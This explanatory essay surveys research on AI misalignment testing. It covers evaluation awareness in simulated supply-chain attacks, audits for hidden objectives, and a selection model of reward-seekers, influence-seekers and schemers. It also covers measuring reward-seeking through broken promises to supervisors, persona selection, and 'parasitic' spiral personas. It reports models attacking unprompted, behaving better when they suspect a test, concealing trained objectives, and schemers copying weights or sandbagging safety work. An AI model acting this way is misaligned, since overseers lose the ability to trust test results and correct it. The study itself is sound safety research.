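The three Claude models released after Mythos 5 hardly ever attacked. OpenAI's models showed the opposite trend, with the newest attacking most. Being caught does not always lead to rejection. According to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the institute tested GPT-6 Astra for such attacks before its public release, and OpenAI later released it. The institute had switched off the model's cyber classifiers, which are filters meant to block this kind of activity, so the test measured what the model would attempt rather than what its users could make it do.

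A low score can also reflect inability. When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 held back, the main reason in their written reasoning was a practical obstacle, such as being unable to open an account. For the newer Claude models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the stated reason was mostly that the attack was harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5's 0% is therefore less reassuring than Opus 5.5's. Opus 4.8's 8% may also be too low, because the model ran out of room in 153 of its 200 runs.

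The newer Claude models also suspected that their conduct was being tested much more often than Mythos 5 did, which raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. They were better at identifying the purpose of the exercise, too, when the researchers asked them afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore do not attribute the improvement to better values. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that improved training may have contributed.

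A model that suspects it is being tested can distort the results in either direction, depending on what it suspects. If it believes its victims are imaginary, it may attack more freely than it would in real life, and the test will overstate the danger. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, which was true, so its 32% may be too high as an estimate of its behaviour on a real network. The concern about the newer Claude models is that they may behave better than usual because they believe someone is checking their conduct, in which case the test will understate the danger.

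Mythos 5 attacked in 60% of runs and Opus 5 in 1%. Suppose that Opus 5 is just as ready to attack, but never does so once it suspects a test of its conduct. If its suspicion arose in runs at random, it would have to suspect a test in about 98% of them to bring its attack rate down to 1%. If it became suspicious only in runs where it would otherwise have attacked, 59% would be enough. If its real rate of suspicion is below 59%, something besides suspicion must also have reduced its attacks.

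Researchers can't tell from the transcripts how often Mythos 5 suspected that its conduct was being tested. It mentioned such a test in 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified the exercise as a test of its conduct 45% of the time. The question may have prompted the idea, or Mythos 5 may have suspected a test during the run without writing it down.

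### Telling better conduct from better recognition

A model may do well on tests because its conduct has improved or only because it has become better at recognising them. When it does not suspect a test, its attack rate should stay low if its conduct has improved, but go back up if only its recognition has.

The most direct approach is to change how strongly a model suspects a test while keeping the task the same. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) did this with OpenAI models they had trained not to act covertly, for example by withholding relevant information from users. The training reduced covert actions by one of the models, o3, from 13% to 0.4% of test runs, but the models' reasoning often mentioned that they might be under evaluation. Covert actions became less frequent when the researchers raised this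 awareness and more frequent when they lowered it. They concluded that awareness might account for part of the improvement. Their experiment does not settle the question for the Claude models of 2026, but the same method could be used on them.

Another approach is to make tests harder to recognise. Needham's measure can track progress, since models would score 0.5, no better than chance, on a perfectly realistic test. Järviniemi and colleagues are working on more realistic simulations, and they left GPT-6 Astra out of their replay of the July incident because it recognised the simulation too often. Realism may become harder to achieve as models improve. The share of runs in which a model stated that its tool results were fabricated rose from under 10% for GPT-5.5 to 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 89% for GPT-6 Astra.

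Testers can also do what finally worked for Ofria and watch what systems do in actual use. Real misconduct is rare and can be hard to spot, so this requires a lot of data and good monitoring, and the harm may already have happened by the time testers find it. But they don't have to make a test realistic, and they would catch an error that ordinary tests can miss, in which a model mistakes real life for a test. That error is dangerous if the model behaves badly whenever it thinks nothing is real. OpenAI found that models suspected a simulation in 0.76% of its internal use. In an earlier incident that Anthropic investigated, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup had connected it to the real internet.

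Companies already rely on test results of this kind to argue that their models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) addressed the risk that its models might cause a catastrophe through misalignment, or behaviour that departs from what their developers intended. It argued, among other things, that severe, widespread misalignment was unlikely to have escaped the company's tests. It also listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness might be more common than the company believed.

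METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined this part of the argument in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section* in October 2026. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July. METR based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than on Anthropic's training or safeguards having made them safe. It described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal it if the risk were higher. After seeing examples left out of the public version, METR also judged Anthropic's monitoring weaker than the public evidence had suggested.

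METR's doubts correspond to the catch rate for hidden faults among the thousand candidates. The review is not evidence that Anthropic's models have such faults. But reassurance based on models' limited capabilities will weaken as models become more capable, unless detection methods also improve.

### Searching for a hidden objective

There is some evidence that they can improve. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that Anthropic set up to see whether investigators could find a deliberately concealed fault. The researchers trained a language model to seek high scores from reward models, even where this made its answers worse for the user. They did this partly by giving it documents that described invented biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The model began putting chocolate into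 recipes where it did not belong. It also exploited biases that it had read about but had never been rewarded for exploiting, which suggests that it had learned the general objective and not just specific tricks. Further training taught it not to reveal this objective when asked.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the training data for suspicious material, tried unusual prompts that might reveal the objective, and used a technique that breaks the activity inside a network into parts that a person can interpret. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed to find the objective.

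The game was easier than a real audit in some ways. The teams knew there was something to find, and the training data included documents about the biases that the model exploited. A fault that emerged by accident during training might not have such documents pointing to it. One planted objective is also weak evidence of how often audits succeed in general. Still, the result shows that people who can look inside a model can find a fault that stays hidden from those who can only talk to it, which is the position of the fourth team and most customers.

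How much such an audit helps depends on when the developer runs it. Suppose the audit catches three quarters of all hidden faults. If the developer of the thousand candidates used it in the first round of testing and then retrained all the flagged models with the same 30% failure rate, about 29 hidden faults would remain, because most of them come from the retraining. If the developer kept the original test, retrained the flagged models, and only then ran the audit and discarded the models it caught, about 8 would remain.

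## Which motives would survive both training and testing?

In Anthropic's auditing game, researchers gave the model its hidden objective. With an ordinary model, nobody knows beforehand what aims training has produced, and good behaviour may not reveal them. A coding assistant that aims to write working programs and one that aims for high marks will produce the same code whenever working code earns high marks. Their behaviour differs only when the two aims conflict, which may not happen until after release.

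In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris predict motives from the single principle that a pattern of computation inside a model gains influence if the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. A pattern has a lot of influence if, in many situations, the model would act very differently without it. They call a pattern a motivation, or an "X-seeker", if it favours actions that the model expects to bring about some outcome X. X can be as small as a closing bracket after every opening one. Describing a network this way helps predict what it will do, but doesn't imply that anything inside it resembles a human desire.

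### The path from action to influence

Their main example is a coding assistant in reinforcement learning. Its reward is the number of test cases it passes plus a score from a reward model. Mallen and Shlegeris draw the process as a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. In order, the steps are roughly these:

1. The assistant writes a program and a message to the user.
2. The program passes some of the test cases, and the reward model scores the answer. A few test cases contain mistakes, so correct code fails them.
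3. The passes and the score add up to the reward.
4. Training strengthens the patterns that led to high-reward actions.
5. Those patterns influence what the assistant does in deployment, meaning its real use.
6. That influence has effects in the world, such as income for the company or, in the field's stock example of an arbitrary goal, more paperclips.

We can estimate how fit a motive is by finding the outcome it aims at in this chain and asking whether a system good at achieving that outcome would also increase its own influence at step 5. A system that wants as many paperclips as possible in the long run needs influence in deployment to get them made, so it will try to earn reward now. We can predict this without working out its individual actions.

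Whether training strengthens a motive depends partly on what the system can do. For example, a system might pursue a high number in the log file where the training program records rewards. If it can raise the number only by passing tests, training strengthens the motive, because passing tests also raises the real reward. If it can edit the log file directly, it gets the high number without raising the real reward, so training doesn't strengthen the motive.

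### Five kinds of system

Suppose that one of ten test cases is mistaken, and that the reward model gives up to five points, one of them for flattery. These numbers are invented to make the comparison easier to follow.

A system with the *intended motives* tries to do what its users and developers want. It passes nine tests, doesn't flatter anybody, and earns 13 points out of 15. It loses the other two points only because the reward has two flaws, each of which lowers its score by one.

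A *reward-seeker* pursues reward for its own sake. It adds a special case to its program to pass the faulty test, flatters the user, and earns all 15 points.

An *influence-seeker* pursues its own continued influence on behaviour. Reward is the only route to influence in this graph, so the influence-seeker also earns 15 points. Mallen and Shlegeris group reward-seekers and influence-seekers as *fitness-seekers*, systems that pursue selection, or something that closely causes it, for its own sake. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that there is no particular reason to think reward-seekers are the most likely type of fitness-seeker, and that the boundaries between the types are blurry.

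A *schemer* wants influence as a means to a goal that lies beyond selection, at step 6. It also earns 15 points. The goal need not be sinister. Mallen and Shlegeris count Claude 3 Opus as an occasional schemer because in some experiments it acted strategically to protect its concern for animal welfare or for avoiding harm.

The last kind is a *bundle of narrow habits*, which Mallen and Shlegeris call a kludge. One habit handles mistaken tests, another produces flattery when a reward model is scoring, and no general aim connects them. If the habits cover everything that comes up in training, the bundle also earns 15 points, but it does worse on a new task for which it has no habit. Anthropic researchers have produced a model of this sort, which cheated for reward in coding tasks but behaved well in chat.

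The kind the developers wanted therefore earns the least reward. The other four tie for the most, so reward alone can't distinguish between them.

### The honest test

Developers can distinguish some of these motives with what Mallen and Shlegeris call an *honest test*. They credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A reward-seeker accepts because it wants the reward, even though it may well expect the developers to try to remove this tendency before release. An influence-seeker declines because exposure would reduce its influence more than the reward could increase it.

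| System | What it pursues | Reward in the example | Response to the honest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended motives | What users and developers want | 13 | Declines |
| Reward-seeker | Reward | 15 | Accepts |
| Influence-seeker | Its own influence in deployment | 15 | Declines |
| Schemer | A goal that influence would serve | 15 | Usually declines |
| Bundle of habits | No general aim | Up to 15 | Depends on the habits |

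Acceptance is informative, but refusal is ambiguous, since the best kind of system and the two most calculating kinds all decline.

Release tests can reject motives that training rewarded, which Mallen and Shlegeris describe as a double bind for misaligned motives. A reward-seeker that takes every reward reveals itself, and one that holds back does worse in training. Many bundles of habits face the same problem, because a habit of cheating on tests shows up when someone looks for it. Influence-seekers and schemers have less trouble, since they are trying to reach deployment and passing inspection helps them get there.

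A small calculation, again using only invented inputs, shows both effects. Imagine many separate training runs, each ending with one dominant motive. Suppose reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of each flawed kind of motive, relative to the intended motives, by five. The developers then test every model and discard those that fail.

| Dominant motive | Share before reinforcement learning | Share after it | Chance of passing the tests | Share of released models |
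|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended motives | 80% | 44.4% | 95% | 70.7% |
| Bundle of habits | 14% | 38.9% | 30% | 19.5% |
| Reward-seeker | 4% | 11.1% | 10% | 1.9% |
| Influence-seeker | 1% | 2.8% | 90% | 4.2% |
| Schemer | 1% | 2.8% | 80% | 3.7% |

Testing reverses much of the harm done by training, raising the share of models with intended motives from 44% to 71%. But the combined share of influence-seekers and schemers rises from 2% at the start to 5.6% after training and 7.9% after testing. About 60% of all models pass the tests, so any kind that passes more often than that increases its share. If the tests stopped half of the influence-seekers and half of the schemers, their combined share would fall to 4.8%.

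The high pass rate for schemers is the most doubtful number in the table. A schemer may have reasons to take risks that an influence-seeker would avoid, such as trying to copy its weights to another computer, strike a deal with the developers, or do deliberately poor work on safety research. It also has to tell real opportunities from honeypots, which are fake ones that developers set up to see what the model does. Mallen and Shlegeris think early schemers might often mistake a honeypot for a real opportunity and reveal themselves. An influence-seeker has fewer chances to make that mistake because it isn't looking for opportunities to attack.

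It matters a great deal whether the AI that passes training and testing is a fitness-seeker or a schemer. Mallen and Shlegeris call fitness-seekers in a certain sense "more controllable", because after release they seem somewhat likely to keep doing whatever earns reward or approval. A schemer is likely to seek long-term power, since that is useful for almost any long-term goal.

Retraining a model on close copies of the tests it failed may also create a new drive to behave well in evaluations, or increase evaluation awareness. Mallen and Shlegeris believe something like this happened to some extent with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

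### What else decides the outcome

The calculation began with 80% of runs leaning towards the intended motives, and the results depend heavily on that figure. Mallen and Shlegeris make the same point by comparing their model to Bayesian inference, in which the final probability of a hypothesis depends on its starting probability as well as the evidence. A motive that training favours strongly can still lose if it was very unlikely to begin with. They use "implicit priors" to mean everything that affects the outcome besides selection on behaviour.

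Pretraining supplies the first of these. Even after reinforcement learning, current models behave much as their pretraining would suggest. They fall well short of the highest possible reward, partly because training can't reinforce what a model never tries. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* extends this point from actions to motives. A model might do the same good deed from any of several motives, but training can reinforce only the motives the model acts on.

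Simplicity may favour fitness-seekers and schemers. One general aim can produce high-scoring behaviour in every situation, and a network may need fewer weights to represent it than to represent hundreds of separate habits. Speed favours habits, which need hardly any reasoning. Schemers are slower because they have to work out that earning reward now will serve their goals later, a step reward-seekers can skip. Schemers' disadvantage may be small, though, because they can also develop habits and rely on them for routine work.

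Almost any long-term goal gives a system a reason to seek influence, so there are vastly more possible schemers than possible fitness-seekers, and training might seem more likely to produce a schemer. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), which Mallen and Shlegeris draw on, calls this the *counting argument*. One reader objected that counting possibilities proves nothing without an account of which ones neural networks tend to learn. That seems right, since language models learn to write English sentences even though there are far more random strings of letters.

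Even a schemer that forms early in training may not last. During training it only has to earn reward, so the machinery that connects reward to its further goal goes unused. That machinery could degrade, leaving a plain reward-seeker.

The order of events may also matter. If the grader penalises a few crude attempts at cheating early on, the model may avoid that whole type of cheating for the rest of training, even though a subtler version would have been rewarded. Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that their model won't be of much use if early accidents like this dominate. Developers also switch between training objectives or interleave them. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* proposes that this can produce systems that generalise across environments, follow a different policy in each, or continually change strategies. The result would depend on how easily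 the model can tell the environments apart and how strongly training pushes it to reuse the same circuitry.

### Variety in training

Researchers have tried to work out mathematically one advantage that reward-seeking has over narrow habits, and Puria (2026) summarises the mechanism in *Puria's Shortform*. When a behaviour earns high reward, training makes the model more skilled at it and strengthens the motive behind it, at the expense of other motives the model might have acted on. Both effects carry over to other tasks, especially similar ones. Training on all kinds of tasks can therefore strengthen reasoning about what the grader wants, whereas a habit that suits one kind of task gains strength mainly from that kind.

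*Physics of RL* (2026) builds a simplified mathematical model of this process and finds that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to win. With enough variety, reward-seeking dominates even if it starts out very rare. Each time its starting probability drops tenfold, the variety needed for it to dominate rises by about the same factor as it did for the previous drop.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can measure them instead of relying on verbal arguments. Apollo Research argues that developers need to identify the pressures behind misaligned traits before they can design remedies for the root cause. The researchers checked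 the framework against several kinds of reinforcement learning.

Whether training favors reward-seeking over narrow habits may depend more on the number of reward functions than on the variety of tasks. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that a company might train on thousands of tasks but score them with only a handful of reward functions. A model with one habit for each reward function could then earn the maximum reward without being a general reward-seeker.

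### Measuring reward-seeking

Reward-seeking is easy to confuse with *reward hacking*, which means earning high reward through actions that the designers did not intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of an AI-controlled boat in a racing game that scored points by spinning in circles. The AI was hacking its reward but could not have been seeking it, because it had no concept of reward. A different model might consider cheating to pass some tests, reason that a grader would probably notice, and write honest code instead. That model would be seeking reward without hacking it, and its behaviour would look perfect.

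So researchers can't measure reward-seeking by counting bad actions. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) instead changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed to match. A reward-seeker should start doing whatever it now believes the grader likes.

Telling a model in its instructions what the grader likes works badly, because the model may not believe the claim or may recognise the set-up as a test. In one case, GPT-5.5 wrote what users wanted instead, apparently because it took the mention of a grader for a trap. The researchers therefore trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, academic papers and company memos, that presented the claim as fact. The documents described what the grader rewards but never showed an AI acting on it, because the model might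 simply have copied that behaviour.

One more problem remained. A model that learns its grader prefers a certain style might assume that users prefer it too, and adopt it for their sake. Højmark and colleagues prevented this by setting the grader against somebody else. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader preferred style f and users preferred the opposite, and a second copy on the reverse. Their measure was

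grader gap = (rate of f when the grader wants f and users don't) − (rate of f when users want f and the grader doesn't)

The gap is zero for a model that ignores both the grader and users, 100 percentage points for one that always obeys the grader, and −100 for one that always obeys users. For f, the researchers chose matters of taste in programming, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. They also tested conflicts between the grader and OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, between the grader and an imaginary European law about code style.

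They applied the method to copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader as the run went on. Its preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little, so it had not just become more obedient to authority generally.

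A further experiment tested honesty instead of matters of taste. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but then could not finish its task without it. One set of documents taught that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other set taught the reverse.

| Copy of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
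|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late copy already broke the promise about 87% of the time before reading any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to be dishonest. They made it honest nine times out of ten once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A developer whose test gave the model that impression would have recorded very good behaviour from a system that otherwise mostly broke its promise.

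Højmark and colleagues also checked whether their method could detect known motives. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measured gap always favoured the party that the version had been trained to please. They then tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack its rewards. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, reports a much smaller shift in a second model, Kimi K2.5, which had also learned hacking less thoroughly.

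These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, but weaker evidence that it usually does. The o3 copies were intermediate versions that the public never used, and the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, repeated the method on copies of OLMo 3 from before and after its reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and did not find the effect. This is some evidence that this kind of training doesn't automatically produce reward-seeking, though one student project on a different model can't overturn the o3 result.

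The method also can't distinguish a reward-seeker from a schemer. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking broadly enough to include systems that want the grader's approval as a means to something else, and these systems would follow the grader in the experiments just as those that want approval for its own sake would. A test that makes the model an honest offer might separate the two, if the model believed the offer.

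### Characters learned in pretraining

The discussion so far assumes that reward builds up a model's motives piece by piece. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic propose instead that most of the material is there before reinforcement learning starts. To predict text written by and about millions of people, a network has to learn to simulate them, along with fictional characters and the AIs of science fiction. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, which they call the Assistant. On this view, someone who talks to Claude is talking to something like a character in a story that the network generates.

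The account predicts that training the Assistant to give a particular answer to a request will make it more like the sort of character who would give that answer. The resemblance should extend to every trait, including some that nobody scored.

Several odd results fit this. When researchers trained models to slip security holes into code, the models also began to say they wanted to harm people or take over the world. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the user had asked for insecure code, presumably because writing it on request is little evidence of a person's character. In GPT-4o, the internal feature that most strongly controlled this kind of broad misbehaviour was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on statements that an AI called Pangolin answers in German. The model answered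 in German when told to respond as Pangolin, although it had never seen an example of this.

Even scheming could come from stories in the training data. Marks and colleagues wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, which mentioned not revealing a secret goal, and the model then wrote that the goal was to make paperclips. They find it extremely implausible that anything in its later training rewarded this. A well-known thought experiment features a rogue AI that makes paperclips, so the model was probably playing a familiar role. Because the researchers had prompted that role, the episode shows where such a goal might come from but gives no reason to think that Claude has one.

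Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour its character explains. At one extreme, the network is a neutral simulator and only the character has goals. At the other, the network has alien goals and plays the Assistant to further them. They also describe a possibility in between, where a company trains for user engagement and the network might learn to switch to whichever character keeps a given user talking. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement even though none of its characters cared about it.

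An experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that the Assistant character's preferences can affect what the model writes for others. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a message in which a user was about to flip a coin. Heads meant Claude would get a probability puzzle, a task it likes, and tails meant it would get a request for help with mass poisoning. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, although these were the user's words and not the Assistant's. Before its later training, the same network chose heads and tails at close to equal rates in many variations of the experiment. Marks and colleagues do not think results like this settle how complete their account is.

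The two accounts are partly compatible. Mallen and Shlegeris already include pretraining among the things that affect the outcome, and under the persona account, pretraining contributes whole characters, each with its own set of traits. The accounts differ more in what they predict for a model that has learned to cheat on coding tests. If training selects characters, such a model should become somewhat dishonest elsewhere too, but the cheating may stay a narrow habit if training selects whatever earns reward. The insecure-code experiments favour the first prediction, and the Anthropic model that cheated in code and behaved well in chat favours the second.

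More reinforcement learning will probably shift models' motives towards reward. Networks that start from random weights have learned to play chess and Go better than any human without seeing a human game, so training can produce goal-directed behaviour without a character. Marks and colleagues expect their persona account to become less accurate if reinforcement learning grows massively, though they had not noticed this happening during 2025, when it grew a good deal. The late copies of o3 look like an early case of reward becoming the main motive. A defender of the persona account could answer that training had selected a familiar character there too, the student who works only for grades.

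### Motives that change on reflection

Neither account covers in much detail what a system might do with its motives once it can think about them. Oliver Habryka raised this when LessWrong, the online forum that hosts much of this debate, featured the behavioural selection model. Habryka praised the model but expects reflection to be one of the main forces that shape the motives of powerful AIs. A system with conflicting habits might notice the conflict, decide which habits it endorses, and generalise those into a principle. Training and testing would have acted only on the habits, so no grader or tester would have scored the resulting principle.

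Mallen and Shlegeris had briefly allowed for this, noting that long chains of reasoning could lead to preferences with little connection to the behaviour that got a system selected. In a later clarification, Mallen agreed that reflection might be the dominant cause of AI motives. Mallen still considers the model quite predictive for the short and medium term, because current AIs tend to lose coherence over very long tasks and accumulate errors instead of correcting them. Culture shapes human motives a great deal, as natural selection does, and Mallen expects it to shape AI motives too once AIs can keep reliable memories, learn continually and communicate with their other copies. Their motives could then keep changing during deployment, after the last test before release.

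## How far does the comparison with parasites hold?

Several writers have compared AI systems that exploit people's approval or attention to parasites. A parasite can harm its host without having motives, as a tapeworm does when it takes its host's food. Biologists classify close relationships between species by who gains and who loses. In *mutualism*, both partners gain. In *commensalism*, one gains and the other is unaffected. In *parasitism*, one gains and the other, its host, is harmed.

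The philosopher Rachael Brown and the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks applied this definition of a parasite to smartphones in a 2025 paper, which they summarise in Open Forum's *The six-legged smart phone*. They think the relationship began as a mutualism, because phones helped people find their way and stay in touch. Some popular apps then came to serve app makers and advertisers better than users, who suffered lost sleep, weaker offline relationships and mood disorders as a result. In ANU's *Smartphones* (2025), a statement from the Australian National University, Brown says that phones often thwart people's expressed goals to achieve those of the companies, which makes users and phones like hosts and parasites "at least some of the time". Downes (2025) quotes the paper's milder description of phones as "symbiotic partners".

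A relationship can shift from mutually beneficial to parasitic, or back. On the Great Barrier Reef, small fish called cleaner wrasse eat parasites and dead skin off larger fish, which benefits both. Sometimes a wrasse bites the larger fish instead. The larger fish may then chase it away or stop visiting, which deters most wrasse from biting. Brown and Brooks conclude that a host must be able to detect exploitation and respond to it. They doubt that phone users can do either on their own, since companies don't advertise how their apps hold attention, and people need their phones for banking and government services.

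### Finding the host

In AI, the host and what it loses differ from case to case, and so does the thing that gets copied.

| Possible parasite | Host | What the host loses | How copies get made | Host's defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion app that pressures users to stay | The user | Attention, money | Renewals, and successors built the same way | Leaving, bad publicity |
| Assistant whose errors go unnoticed | The firm that uses it | Money, misplaced trust | Renewed contracts, reuse as a base for new models | Tests, checks on results |
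| Text that AI agents pass to one another | The agents and their owners | Computing power, unfinished work | Agents save the text and send it on | Warnings, filters |

The comparison fits the passed-on text best. It fits chatbots less well because a tapeworm produces its own eggs, while a chatbot has a successor only if a company builds one. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey points out in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) that today's AI systems persist and accumulate changes through retraining, without reproducing independently. Something people made can still be their parasite. Rainey describes comparable cases, including the facial tumours of Tasmanian devils, which began as an animal's own cells and now spread from one devil to another as a separate lineage.

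Whether a system counts as a parasite also depends on what its user would have had without it. A student whose chatbot teaches them statistics and flatters their essays may be worse off than with an honest chatbot but better off than with none. Biologists usually ask how the host would do without the partner, so by their standard many sycophantic chatbots are mutualists that sometimes cheat, like the wrasse. The same model can also be a mutualist for one user and a parasite for another.

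### The cuckoo's egg

Cuckoos show how a host's mistakes can shape a parasite. A common cuckoo lays its egg in the nest of a smaller bird, such as a reed warbler. If the warblers accept the egg, the cuckoo chick pushes their own eggs out of the nest and they lose the whole brood. Warblers throw out some eggs that look wrong, so a cuckoo egg is more likely to survive if it resembles theirs. Over many generations, the cuckoos that use warbler nests have evolved to lay eggs that look like warbler eggs.

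Suppose that warblers reject 80% of poorly matched cuckoo eggs and 20% of well-matched ones. A well-matched egg has four times the chance of surviving. If 1% of cuckoos lay well-matched eggs, and daughters lay eggs like their mothers', the share rises to about 4% after one generation, 39% after three and 91% after five. Good matches spread only because the warblers are choosy but fallible. A good match would bring no advantage if they accepted every egg, and if they never made a mistake, no match would be good enough. The warblers can't simply become stricter, because they would start throwing out their own eggs.

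Human evaluators are also choosy but fallible, so their choices favour resemblance to the real thing too.

But a model that would have failed a test can pass by becoming better, while a cuckoo egg can only look like a warbler egg. A fallible evaluator therefore still selects for quality when being good is easier than just looking good. Evaluators also have defences that warblers lack, since they can write a new test in a day, share what they learn and look inside the model, as the teams in Anthropic's auditing game did.

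Other differences make the human position worse. Warblers that accept cuckoos leave fewer offspring, so natural selection improves their recognition, whereas a paid rater who approves a wrong answer usually loses nothing. Developers also make the next generation of models, as warblers do not for cuckoos, and retraining can hide a fault instead of removing it. Each line of female cuckoos specialises in one kind of host, while a chatbot can pick up a user's opinions from the conversation and match them immediately.

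### The trade-off between harm and spread

A parasite that takes more from its host may make more copies of itself, but it may also lose the host sooner. Biologists use *virulence* to mean how much a parasite harms its host. A small model shows why moderately virulent parasites can spread best.

Let h be the rate at which a parasite's harm causes it to lose hosts, because they die, fall ill or quit. Hosts also leave for unrelated reasons, at rate k. Suppose that each host passes the parasite on at a rate of b√h, where b is a constant. The square root gives harm diminishing returns, so four times the harm brings only twice the spread. A host lasts 1/(k + h) months on average, so the number of new hosts that each host produces is

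R = b√h / (k + h)

The parasite becomes more common if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. Setting the derivative of R to zero gives k + h = 2h, so R is highest when h = k, which means the parasite loses as many hosts to the harm it does as to all other causes combined.

If copying doesn't depend on the host surviving or staying, harm no longer shortens the time available for spreading. The h in the denominator disappears, leaving R = b√h/k, which keeps rising with h. The table compares the two cases for k = 0.1 per month and b = 1.

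| Harm rate h | R if copying needs the host | R if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 1.26 | 1.58 |
| 0.1 | 1.58 | 3.16 |
| 0.4 | 1.26 | 6.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 9.49 |

The best level of harm also rises with k. An app that most people drop within a week has more to gain by exploiting them than one they would otherwise keep for years.

This model is only an illustration, because nobody has measured b, h or k for an AI system and the square root is a convenient choice. The model also assumes that a harmless system doesn't spread at all, which is false because people recommend useful tools. Suppose each host also passes the system on at a rate of 1 per month because it is useful. With the same b and k, the most successful harm rate falls from 0.1 to about 0.0024, because driving a host away now also ends that host's recommendations.

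### Lopez's spiral personas

The best-known claim that AI parasites already exist comes from the researcher Adele Lopez, in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (September 2025). Lopez read hundreds, possibly thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit, looking for people whose chatbots seemed to be directing them. Lopez did this without an AI assistant, in case one distorted the results.

In a typical case, someone reports in April 2025 that their ChatGPT has "awakened". It has taken on a *persona*, a character with its own name that claims to be self-aware. The person introduces it on Reddit, and posts about it gradually replace posts about their earlier interests. The two call themselves a "dyad", and the AI writes more and more of what they post. Many of these personas were preoccupied with "the Spiral", a symbol of consciousness, unity and growth, so Lopez named them spiral personas.

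Some dyads began projects that could spread the pattern. They wrote "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots, and "spores", longer files that let a particular persona continue in a new chat or on another company's model. They also founded online communities, campaigned for AI rights and published manifestos, often with the stated aim of getting into future models' training data. Lopez first said that such projects developed very consistently. CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, Lopez's updated account from March 2026, found them in only about 30% of cases.

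Lopez found almost no cases like this before January 2025, a few after that, and a sharp increase at the start of April. GPT-4o seemed to start the vast majority of cases, though other models could sustain them. The increase came before the sycophantic update of late April, so Lopez suspects an earlier change to GPT-4o on March 27. The effects on users ranged from preventing suicide to causing it. Most cases did not involve psychosis, but Lopez still judged most of them parasitic, mainly because the personas reinforced false beliefs.

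Public posts can show that the pattern existed, roughly when it appeared and how similar the accounts were, but not how common it was, because people who shrugged off such a conversation had no reason to post. Lopez lists heavy cannabis use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism among the strongest predictors, but there was no comparison group of GPT-4o users, so these traits may only describe people who post about awakened AIs. Lopez also had few full transcripts, so it is often unclear whether the user or the chatbot introduced an idea. The judgement that most cases were harmful is one reader's impression.

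According to TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?*, Lopez estimated about 10,000 cases at one point in 2025. That would be one for every 50,000 weekly ChatGPT users that April. The estimate is very uncertain, but even if the true number was ten times higher, the pattern was rare.

Similar themes appear in private conversations, which is partial evidence that they are not just a style people adopt for Reddit. The chat logs in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) include talk of AI sentience, rituals and a form of mysticism that one user created with a chatbot.

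### Contagion or a common cause?

A parasite spreads from host to host. Spiral personas might instead have appeared independently, as a drug's side effect does in different patients, because the same model tends to produce the same character for users who steer it in a certain direction.

Some of Lopez's evidence points this way. Users were upset to find that other people had "stolen" insights they had reached with their own AI, which suggests that people had reached the same insights independently. According to CivAI, GPT-4o also produced consistent spiral themes without a seed and with little encouragement. But about half the seeds that Lopez tried brought out a similar persona, even in ChatGPT 5. Both processes probably happened, and we can't tell from the posts how much each contributed.

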